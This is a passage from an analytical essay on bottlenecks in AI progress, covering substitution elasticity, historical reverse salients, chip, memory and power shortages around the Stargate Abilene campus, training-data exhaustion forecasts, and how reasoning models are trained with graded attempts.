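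As the elasticity falls towards zero, the formula turns into the rule that the weakest part sets the limit. At an elasticity of exactly 1 it becomes the square root of A × B. Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and A rises tenfold:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 0.1 + ½) = 1.8.
- At 1, output is √10 = 3.2.
- At 2, r is ½, and output is (½ × √10 + ½)² = 4.3.

The table also includes a thousandfold rise. Its last column shows a repair, in which engineers raise one input from a tenth of the other's level to match it.

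| Elasticity | Level inputs, one raised 10 times | Level inputs, one raised 1,000 times | Lagging input raised 10 times to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 2.3 |

Low elasticity leads to long periods in which progress outside the lagging part achieves little, and to larger jumps when somebody repairs that part. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never more than double, however far one input gets ahead. People often cite low elasticity as a reason to expect slow progress in AI, and the middle columns support this. The last column shows that the harder it is for one part to replace another, the more the system gains when the lagging part is repaired.

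Forecasts based on this formula are very sensitive to the elasticity. With level inputs, output can at most double at an elasticity of 0.5, rise 16-fold at 0.8 and rise 512-fold at 0.9, while at 1 or above it has no ceiling. This makes AI research hard to forecast, because estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power differ widely. The elasticity also tends to be higher when there is more time to adjust. A utility that is short of generators on a winter evening can do almost nothing about it, but over ten years its engineers can redesign the whole network.

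### Measuring how far a part lags

Historians who write about reverse salients rarely say how far behind the lagging parts were. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, proposed measuring the gap as the performance available to the lagging part minus the performance it uses. They applied this measure to computer games between 1996 and 2006, using the speeds of Intel and AMD processors as the available performance and the minimum speed required by each of about 1,200 games as the performance in use. They then did the same for the memory on graphics chips.

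Games lagged behind the hardware throughout. The gap in processor speed widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed. The gap in graphics memory kept growing. Part of that growth comes from measuring the gap by subtraction, because graphics memory usually increased by doubling, as Dedehayir and Mäkinen point out. If games always needed half the memory of the newest chip, the gap would grow from 8 megabytes when the chip had 16 to 256 megabytes when it had 512, though games would be no further behind in any useful sense. A ratio would avoid this problem, and calculating the size of a jump also requires one.

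It is less clear that games needed a repair. A studio that requires the newest processor loses every customer with an older one, and Dedehayir and Mäkinen suggest that studios held back until enough people had bought the hardware. Meanwhile, chip makers kept improving their products. The measure can't distinguish these explanations, as its inventors admit. It can show that an overhang exists, but not that anyone is about to use it or will use it all at once. The gap in processor speed took at least three years to shrink, since each studio decided independently when to raise its requirements. A gap can also shrink because the leading part has slowed down.

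### Smooth progress or lurches

Interdependence can be a reason to expect smooth progress. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into a technology, the work splits into many smaller problems. Some of the solutions are complements, so the remaining problems still limit progress after one is solved. The makers of PVC plastic, for instance, had trouble first with processing it, then with making good products from it, and then with its health dangers. Other solutions are substitutes, so their contributions add up, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. If 100 independent projects contribute equally, and the result of each typically varies by 50 per cent, the total typically varies by only 5 per cent. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer big ones for later. On this view, large jumps should be rare in any field where many people are working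 hard to improve the same thing, and AI Impacts' historical cases are broadly consistent with this.

This argument is about progress for a given amount of computing power, data and research effort, and it applies much less to progress per year. If AI systems took over much of the research, the effort going into AI could surge within months. Capability might then jump from one month to the next, even while rising quite smoothly with effort.

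Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from interdependence. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that look easier, and that one weakness can stop it from doing a whole job. AI companies then focus on that weakness, and the system improves abruptly when they fix it.

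Mollick's main example is Nano Banana Pro, an image generator from Google. For over a year AI models had been good at summarising a book, but they had to make slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. Image generators were too poor to make them instead. Nano Banana Pro was good enough for Google's NotebookLM program to draw each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. The ability to summarise was clearly an overhang, and Google released it quickly. But slides made with code were already a partial substitute, which limits the repair's value, and at first nobody could edit the new ones. The example shows that a lurch can happen in one kind of task, but it gives little idea of the lurch's size because Mollick doesn't measure the improvement.

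In another of his cases, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, exhaustive surveys of medical evidence. The model did in two days what would have taken people about twelve work-years, and it was more accurate. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so a person still had to deal with those cases. If, purely for illustration, they took up 1 per cent of the original labour, they would add about 28 days at 230 working days a year, and the whole job would take 30 days instead of two. Giving the model access to the files and an email account would then make the job fifteen times faster, even though this is a trivial advance compared with screening 146,000 citations.

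One Useful Thing also gives an example in which progress soon meets the next obstacle. AI can speed up the search for promising drugs, but doctors still have to recruit patients for trials and monitor them, and American regulators require people to review each application. Ten times as many good candidates would mostly lengthen the queue for trials and review.

The two readings disagree about how much a system can usually improve before another lagging part limits it. The case for smoothness is right that the improvement will often be small, because a company has little reason to keep improving parts it can't use and will move the money to whatever is holding the system back. This reasoning fails when somebody else is paying for the stronger parts. People put photographs online for their own reasons, years before any program could learn much from them, and chip makers improved graphics memory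 faster than games could use it. Overhangs can also build up when nobody knows how to remove a known obstacle, or when the law protects it, as it did London's parish boundaries. Jumps should be more common in these conditions than in a field where one budget covers every part.

Even a large jump is weak evidence about what happens in the long run. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) distinguishes three futures. If obstacles multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth stays steady. If innovations pull ahead, each makes the next one easier and growth keeps accelerating. They think people decide which future to expect largely on philosophical grounds, and that science can't settle the matter. That seems right for the next century but too pessimistic for the next few years, because researchers can measure how far particular parts lag and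 how long similar repairs have taken.

### A forecast from 2021

Vannuccini and Prytkova provide a rare chance to check the theory against later events. They argued that AI resembles an electricity grid more than a single device with many uses, and they went through Hughes's concepts one by one, including reverse salients. AI was still a minor technology in most businesses. In a survey of American firms for 2017, fewer than 3 per cent were using or testing machine learning. The lagging parts that they named were all real problems, although events did not always follow the course they expected:

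- **Data.** They expected a shortage of usable data and wanted properly regulated ways to share or trade it. Data did become a constraint, but the developers of language models first got a very long way with text from the public web.
- **Skills.** They expected too few AI programmers and too few managers who understood AI. Leading researchers remained scarce, but AI models learned to write code and so began to supply some of the missing labour themselves.
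- **Chips.** They thought that the standard design of chips suited modern AI badly. Chip makers adapted graphics processors to the work, and developers came to worry more about how many they could get.
- **Software.** They saw too many competing programming tools. Most researchers settled on a few, without any obvious jump in what AI could do.
- **Algorithms.** They complained that AI programs were overspecialised, so that each new task needed its own.

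Vannuccini and Prytkova blamed overspecialisation on the habit of building ever larger models to raise accuracy on one test at a time. They plotted accuracy against model size for two tasks, recognising images and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that each increase in size improved accuracy by less than the one before. They therefore recommended more efficient models and more versatile hardware.

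The repair came from the larger models. By late 2025 One Useful Thing was describing general-purpose language models as very good at medical diagnosis, mathematics and programming. The graphs had been a poor guide because accuracy on a fixed test can't exceed 100 per cent, so it has to level off. They also couldn't show a model gaining the ability to do a different task. The paper mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as an example of excessive size, though the model could already attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples of each. Hughes's theory had helped to identify the right lagging part, but not to choose between two opposite ways of repairing it.

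Naming five real problems is also less impressive than it sounds. Data, skilled people, chips, software and algorithms are nearly everything that AI is made of, so a list of all five would almost certainly include whatever was holding it back. The paper didn't rank them or estimate how far each had fallen behind, so nobody could have used it to predict when AI would jump or by how much.

Its view of control has aged worse. Vannuccini and Prytkova used "control" to mean coordinating the system's growth and managing its applications. They thought this mattered less for AI than for a transport network, because AI's parts fit together loosely, as the Internet's do, and can work without anyone at the centre. This fits thousands of small applications fairly well but fits frontier AI badly, because training one model takes an enormous number of advanced chips, so a chip supplier, a government or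 the developer's own managers can hold up the work.

The paper contained some of the evidence for this. It said a few very large companies dominated the field, and it mentioned export controls on chips, though only as one of the policies that might give AI a different style in each country. It also warned that poor control could let AI develop in harmful directions. It was too cautious about momentum, because it raised the possibility of a new "AI winter", in which disappointed backers lose interest, but investment grew instead.

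### Hindsight and survivors

Vannuccini and Prytkova at least named their lagging parts in advance, which avoids the risk of hindsight in Hughes's theory. Mollick identified image quality as the obstacle only after Google had overcome it, so his example still carries that risk. Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, found that researchers in the field relied mostly on case studies and generalised from them without much sorting. Joerges also quotes a colleague who suspected that a line of technical development looks natural only after the people who expected it have made it happen.

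AI companies could easily produce this effect. If they all believe that memory is what holds AI back, they will spend money on it. When memory improves, their belief will seem correct, even if the same money would have achieved more elsewhere. Fisher and Severini make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. They say that if it ever becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

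The best reply to the charge of hindsight is to look at what people did before the repair. Chicago Edison's second power station shows that the lag was costing the company money before the company could fix it. A forecaster can look for the same sign in AI by finding the part that companies will pay the most to improve slightly. The forecaster also has to estimate how far away the next lagging part is, and publish both judgements with a date. Self-fulfilling beliefs are less of a problem for forecasters than for historians, because a forecast that helps bring about its own outcome is still correct.

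A different objection is that Hughes studied systems that succeeded. If 100 young systems each had to repair five lagging parts in turn, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time, about 33 would get through all five, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. A historian who studied only those 33 would find some 165 lagging parts, all successfully repaired, although one in five of all attempts failed. Anyone who learned from such histories would be too confident that the next obstacle to AI will be overcome. Joerges noticed that scholars credit successes to particular people and blame failures on "the system", which may add to the effect. He also found that the field leans towards gradual change. The choice of cases may partly explain this too, if systems that tried to change too much at once did not last long enough for historians to study them.

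Sovacool and colleagues partly answer this objection with their later phases, which cover systems in trouble, such as American streetcars and British coal. But those systems had all grown large before they declined, so systems that failed to grow are still missing. Failed repairs inside successful systems are more useful here. Edison's engineers never solved the problem of transmitting direct current over long distances, and for decades London's utilities were not free to merge, though everyone involved knew what was wrong.

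Vannuccini and Prytkova recall that AI has been through several cycles of excitement and neglect, and that expert systems, programs that reason from rules, had already reached industry in the 1980s. Someone who said in 1985 that AI lacked computing power and data would have been right, but the result that made the repair obvious came only in 2012, when a deep-learning program won the ImageNet competition in image recognition.

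## Chips, memory and electric power for AI

An AI company needs chips, buildings to hold them and electricity to run them, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. Since 2023 the firms that make and buy AI chips have repeatedly announced what they were short of, and the scarce item has kept changing. Because these statements are dated, a history of AI's physical supply depends less on hindsight than most histories of technology do.

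### From the lithography machine to the data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, does a vast number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the main designers. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that Nvidia-designed chips supplied over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the designers outsource manufacturing.

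Chip production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to process silicon discs called wafers, which it cuts into logic dies, the parts of a chip that calculate. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, mainly because a speck of dust can ruin a chip and the clean rooms that keep dust out are slow to construct.

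High-bandwidth memory, a vertical stack of memory dies, feeds data to the logic dies and is the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. There were more than 20 significant memory makers in the 1990s, but repeated gluts bankrupted one after another. TSMC joins the memory and the logic on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. An order can therefore pass through existing factories in about four months, whereas a new factory takes years to build.

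The finished chips go to a data centre. One that uses a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Securing its electricity can take longer. The median American power plant waited 55 months for its grid connection in 2023, compared with less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that combined-cycle gas turbines, the type the American grid relies on most, have had lead times of up to seven years.

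The chip makers could have started expanding earlier. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, yet TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in each of 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. They had just been through a false boom during the pandemic, when customers placed double orders to secure supply and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders were left with idle capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real. Insull had the same worry about idle generators in Chicago.

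### How the scarcest part moved

In 2023 buyers could not get enough accelerators, and the main bottleneck was TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that joins logic to memory. Its packaging lines could handle about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, a nearly fivefold increase in two years. Even so, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of a packaging shortage.

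Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. By October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts had asked to connect to ERCOT, the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts. The real need is smaller, because developers often apply for several places at once, and since 2000 they have withdrawn 72 per cent of all requests to connect to American grids. Some companies generated their own power. In 2024 the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's company, could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Such power is more expensive and less reliable than grid power, but it was available within months.

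Memory became critical during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers outside China used over 90 per cent of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Logic was therefore an overhang that AI companies could draw on by outbidding smartphone makers. This overhang did not last. Even if AI's demand for wafers only doubled each year, its 12 per cent share would become 48 per cent after two years and 96 per cent after three, unless supply grew too. The newest chips also need TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which filled up first. Those lines went from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to around 100 per cent by the end of the year, with TSMC putting off maintenance to increase output.

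By early 2026 most companies said chips were the main shortage, though they disagreed about which part of the chip. Wei said in January that his customers had told him to fix the shortage of silicon and ignore everything else. In March OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory and added, "It's been power in the past." Microsoft was still naming energy in late 2025. Companies first notice a shortage of whatever they have not yet secured, so one that has already signed for electricity will notice the chip shortage first. The people quoted also have a commercial interest in what they say, and CNAS uses the chip shortage to argue for sending fewer chips to China.

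Memory prices are harder evidence. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers also make high-bandwidth memory, was 369 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 per cent. The average price had therefore risen about 4.5-fold (4.69 ÷ 1.04). One reason is that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more of it means making much less ordinary DRAM.

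The shortage of logic wafers is less visible in prices because TSMC rations the wafers. It reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, and reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that by 15 October Wei would no longer say whether the gap would widen or narrow.

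Memory looks like the scarcest input in late 2026, with advanced logic close behind. Works in Progress argued in June that the main obstacle was instead the wait to connect to the grid. That may well be true for a developer with a site and no connection. But if electricity were the tighter limit everywhere, chips would pile up in warehouses and buyers would have little reason to pay such high prices for memory.

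The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the memory shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will balance demand before late 2028, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030. For logic chips, TSMC's second factory in Arizona is due in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*. When several factories open around the same time, a shortage can turn into a glut, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of later overcapacity in memory. A glut would give AI companies a lot of cheap memory at once, which is one plausible way for the supply of computing power to jump.

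Hughes's cascade, in which one repair exposes the next fault, fits most of this. He did not emphasise that worry about one shortage can help to cause the next, as worry in 2024 probably did. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, and the chip makers then see less reason to expand.

### The Stargate campus at Abilene

Stargate is a programme of data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its first site is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the site's progress from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work per second.

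| Date | Buildings running | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9bn |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8bn |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6bn |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4bn |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2bn |

The whole campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, because cooling and other equipment use power too. Works in Progress puts the expected cost at well over $40 billion, perhaps because its estimate includes more than Epoch AI's.

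Builders began clearing land in mid-2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. The developer, Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, expected to switch on the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish the other six in mid-2026. Both phases ran a few months late, but about 29 months is still fast for building an entire campus that uses as much electricity as a city.

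Crusoe combined grid power with a gas plant on the site. It applied to Texas for a permit for the 360-megawatt plant five months before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and received it six days after applying. To avoid the wait for combined-cycle turbines, it bought smaller ones derived from jet engines, ordering ten from GE Vernova in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025. The plant can supply less than a third of the power for the full campus, but more than the roughly 300 megawatts that the first two buildings need. The rest comes from the grid through a 200-megawatt substation that dates from 2022, before the project existed, and a new one-gigawatt substation.

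Power does not seem to have caused the delay. The gas plant and the new substation looked finished or nearly finished by March 2026, when only two of the eight buildings were running. The delay probably came from work indoors, which satellites can't see. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed four buildings as operating, but a post by Oracle soon implied that only two were, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction. Dates inferred from satellite images can evidently be wrong by a month or two, which matters when judging whether something happened suddenly.

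OpenAI had planned to extend the campus to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that by the end of 2027 the Microsoft site will have 672 megawatts for computers and computing power equivalent to 1.48 million H100s. That is 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt as on the original campus, because the chips are newer. Better chips can partly replace electricity, so the system is less rigid than it would be if its weakest part set the limit.

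### A load that moves all at once

Abilene's peak demand equals about 1.4 per cent of the Texas grid's record. A steady load of that size would be easy to plan for. The difficulty comes from how AI companies train their models, as Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, explain. Grid operators have always counted on load diversity, the tendency of many unrelated customers to use power at different moments. They measure it with the diversity factor:

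diversity factor = sum of each customer's own peak ÷ peak of the whole group

For homes on a local line, the factor is usually between 1.4 and 3. At a factor of 2, the utility needs capacity for only half the sum of the separate peaks, an effect that Insull's business depended on.

A training run has almost no diversity in power demand, because tens of thousands of chips work on one calculation in lockstep and all pause when the program saves its progress or waits for a slow machine. Suppose that 100,000 chips together draw 1,000 megawatts on average and that each chip's demand typically varies by 50 per cent. Total demand would then vary by 500 megawatts if the chips moved in lockstep, but typically by only 1.6 megawatts, or 0.16 per cent (50 per cent divided by the square root of 100,000), if they varied independently.

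AI data-centre campuses can change their demand by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second, while the automatic controls that balance generators against demand work over minutes. Smaller, faster swings also stress transformers and turbine shafts. The load factor, Insull's favourite measure, would not reveal these swings, because a campus can keep a high average demand day and night and still vary sharply from second to second. The grid's controls have fallen behind because the load changed, not because they got worse, just as the magnetic compass fell behind when ships began to be built of iron.

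The worst incident so far shows that data centres can all disconnect at once, but it provides little evidence about training runs. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centres drawing about 1.5 gigawatts to disconnect within seconds, which a regulator compared to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant. The trigger was on the grid's side, and the centres reacted together because their protective equipment was sensitive to the same dip in voltage.

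Data centres have batteries and scheduling software that could smooth their demand, and demand from those that mainly answer users' requests already follows a gentle daily cycle. Bashir and colleagues think the obstacle is mostly institutional. Utilities plan ten or more years ahead and earn regulated returns of around 10 per cent, while cloud companies plan five years ahead, earn about 40 per cent and care most about speed, and the two have little experience of sharing their plans with each other.

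### Who joins the parts together

Chicago's electricity supply had one dominant system builder, Insull, whereas many firms share that role at Abilene. OpenAI supplies the demand and uses the computers. Oracle owns the chips, which Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Crusoe got the permit and built the campus on land run by Lancium, which also works with the Texas government on keeping the grid stable, according to heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

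Crusoe comes closest to Insull on the site itself, but it has no influence over the supply of chips. OpenAI has a wider plan but owns little of what it needs. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

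Google is a better candidate than OpenAI, since it designs chips, owns data centres and develops its own frontier models. But even Google could not get the manufacturing capacity it wanted for 2026, and it rents a large part of its computers to other firms. Musk is more ambitious. His companies have built a data centre with its own power plant and are planning a chip factory called Terafab. TSMC is discussing a partnership in the project, but Wei insists that TSMC operate any factory involved.

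The role is therefore split, much as Hughes found at the Electric Bond and Share Company. As a result, building at Abilene did not stop when OpenAI, the best-known company in AI, dropped the expansion. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest in the site, and Microsoft took it.

Firms further up the supply chain have more power to stop AI's growth, because no cloud company could replace ASML's machines or TSMC's factories within a few years. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about using its bargaining power. So far TSMC has used that power to choose customers and protect its profits. It also slowed AI unintentionally by investing so cautiously in 2023 and 2024. It is doubtful that TSMC would ever slow AI deliberately, since withholding wafers during a boom would cost it revenue.

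Local governments have narrower control. A town can keep a project out, but the developer can look for another town. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a small site, has banned future data centres. The state of Texas could have delayed Abilene by reviewing the gas plant slowly, but it approved the plant in less than a week.

### Did computing capacity jump?

Epoch AI's figures can be used to check whether capacity surged when a shortage eased. Its November 2026 dashboard gives the two rates for new chips and the rate for training. Epoch AI also gives the rates for the world total and for OpenAI, and the doubling time for the largest data centre.

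| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, 2023 | about 6-fold | about 4.6 months |
| Capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| World's total AI computing capacity, 2025 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2024 and 2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
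| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |

New AI chip capacity grew fastest in 2023, when it rose sixfold despite the worst packaging shortage. At the later growth rate, that rise would have taken just under two years, so 2023 added about one extra year of progress. Epoch AI links the surge to demand created by the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and to the arrival of Nvidia's H100. Growth in new capacity slowed in 2024 and 2025, even as the packaging shortage eased.

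TSMC's packaging lines explain part of this. They expanded almost fivefold in two years, while the capacity of new chips grew about 6.3-fold (2.5 × 2.5). The expansion was spread over the whole period and roughly kept pace with output, so no large stock of unpackaged parts built up. Memory and logic production reached capacity soon afterwards. In terms of the weakest-part rule, the gap between the scarcest part and the next scarcest was small.

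Yearly averages can hide jumps of a few months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026. AI chips as a whole take nine months to double, so a doubling in three puts TPUs six months ahead by AI Impacts' method, if the general trend is a fair guide to theirs. There may also be lulls. Epoch AI sees hints that growth has slowed again, perhaps because buyers are waiting for Nvidia's next generation, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

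The computation used to train a frontier model has also grown fairly steadily, about 10,000-fold since 2020, with no clear break. It has grown faster than the supply of chips because developers can train for longer and take a larger share of the world's capacity. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will have to slow to the rate of chip production, unless factories speed up.

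### The installed base as an overhang

Smooth growth in hardware does not guarantee smooth growth in what AI can do. A large installed base of chips is an overhang if somebody finds a much better way to use it. Suppose a new training method made each chip four times as productive. At the 2025 rate of growth, adding chips would take about 15 months to produce the same gain. A developer could get that gain within days by copying the new software to its data centres.

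The longer such a discovery takes, the more hardware will already be available to exploit it. In September 2024 the largest known data centre had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene now has ten times as many, so it can finish a job in one month that would have taken the earlier site ten months. Chips also stay useful for years. The median gap between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years.

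A second reserve is the computing capacity that other users already have. The Epoch AI article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI could in principle have expanded its capacity about seven- to tenfold without anyone making another chip, but it would have had to outbid everyone who was already using the existing chips, so money and contracts would have limited how fast it could grow.

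The strongest point against the overhang argument is that very little of this hardware is idle. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about who gets computing power. A developer that wanted to use a new method at large scale would have to take chips from customers or from other research. That would be a real sacrifice, although a company that believed it had found a fourfold improvement would surely make it.

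Software has also been getting more efficient all along, and users' demand has absorbed the savings. The trend already includes those ordinary gains, so only an unusually large improvement that arrived quickly would produce a jump.

The new method would also have to suit existing chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw calculating capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and the links between chips account for the difference because they matter more for agents than calculating speed does. A method that needed mainly calculation could spread very quickly across the chips already installed. One that needed much more memory per chip would be held back by the current shortage, and its inventors might have to wait for the factories due in 2027 and 2028.

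The overhang also weakens chip makers' hold over AI. If ASML and TSMC stopped work, capacity would stop growing, but existing data centres would keep running and developers could keep improving their methods. Anyone who wanted to stop AI development would have to deal with the companies that own and operate the computers.

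## Training data and the arrival of reasoning models

Those companies also need training data, which until about 2024 was mainly text. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of words that people have put on the web. This text was nearly free, but the supply was limited. Researchers predicted that it would become a lagging part of the system years before anyone could say it had held AI back.

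### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Largely the same team revised this forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). They estimated the usable stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens and gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

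The reasoning is simple enough to retrace. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google had indexed about 250 billion web pages, which together held about 510 trillion tokens. Only 10 to 40 per cent of that text is good enough to train on. But a developer can train on the same text several times, which is worth up to about five times as much data. Taking 20 per cent and a factor of three, for illustration, gives:

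510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 = 306 trillion tokens

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase takes 3.9 years.

The same arithmetic explains why, by the team's own account, the forecast date moved only from 2024 to 2028 when the estimated stock became thirty times larger. The 2022 forecast was based on about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, half of it from sources such as books and scientific papers. The estimate rose after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that repeating text did little harm.

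The date when the stock of text is fully used also depends on how developers train their models. They often "overtrain" a model, using more text than its size calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta overtrained Llama 3-70B tenfold. If everyone overtrained a hundredfold, the stock would have been fully used by 2025. Even then progress would not have stopped, because developers could have trained larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues thought this could be worth up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

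Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so it is hard to say how close they are to the limit. Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human data, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* objects to this framing, noting that almost all these models rely on the public web. Far more text exists elsewhere. The whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, holds perhaps 3,100 trillion tokens, six times as many as the indexed part. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would use private messages on a large scale, because of the law and because competing platforms own them. If so, part of the shortage is due to ownership, much as parish boundaries kept London's utilities small.

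### Text acquires a price

Meanwhile, owners of public text were starting to charge AI developers for it or shut them out. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, reported that technology companies were already paying for data when the revised forecast appeared. Reddit, for example, had licensed its users' posts to Google. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began to block, by default for new customers, the crawlers that AI companies use to copy web pages.

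Two months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement covered only the piracy. Developers could still buy books and scan them. The measures made text more expensive and favoured rich developers, but by then a new training method had made all developers less dependent on finding more text.

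### How a checkable task trains a model

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, describe how this works:

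1. The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug so that a program passes its tests.
2. It makes many separate attempts, perhaps 64, and writes out its reasoning each time.
3. A grader scores each attempt. The grader is usually a program, or another model that follows a marking scheme.
4. The training software adjusts the model to make the successful strategies more likely.

In the simplest version, the size of the adjustment for each attempt depends on its advantage:

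advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

Suppose that 2 attempts out of 64 succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.03, so each success has an advantage of 0.97 and each failure −0.03. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the computing power used.

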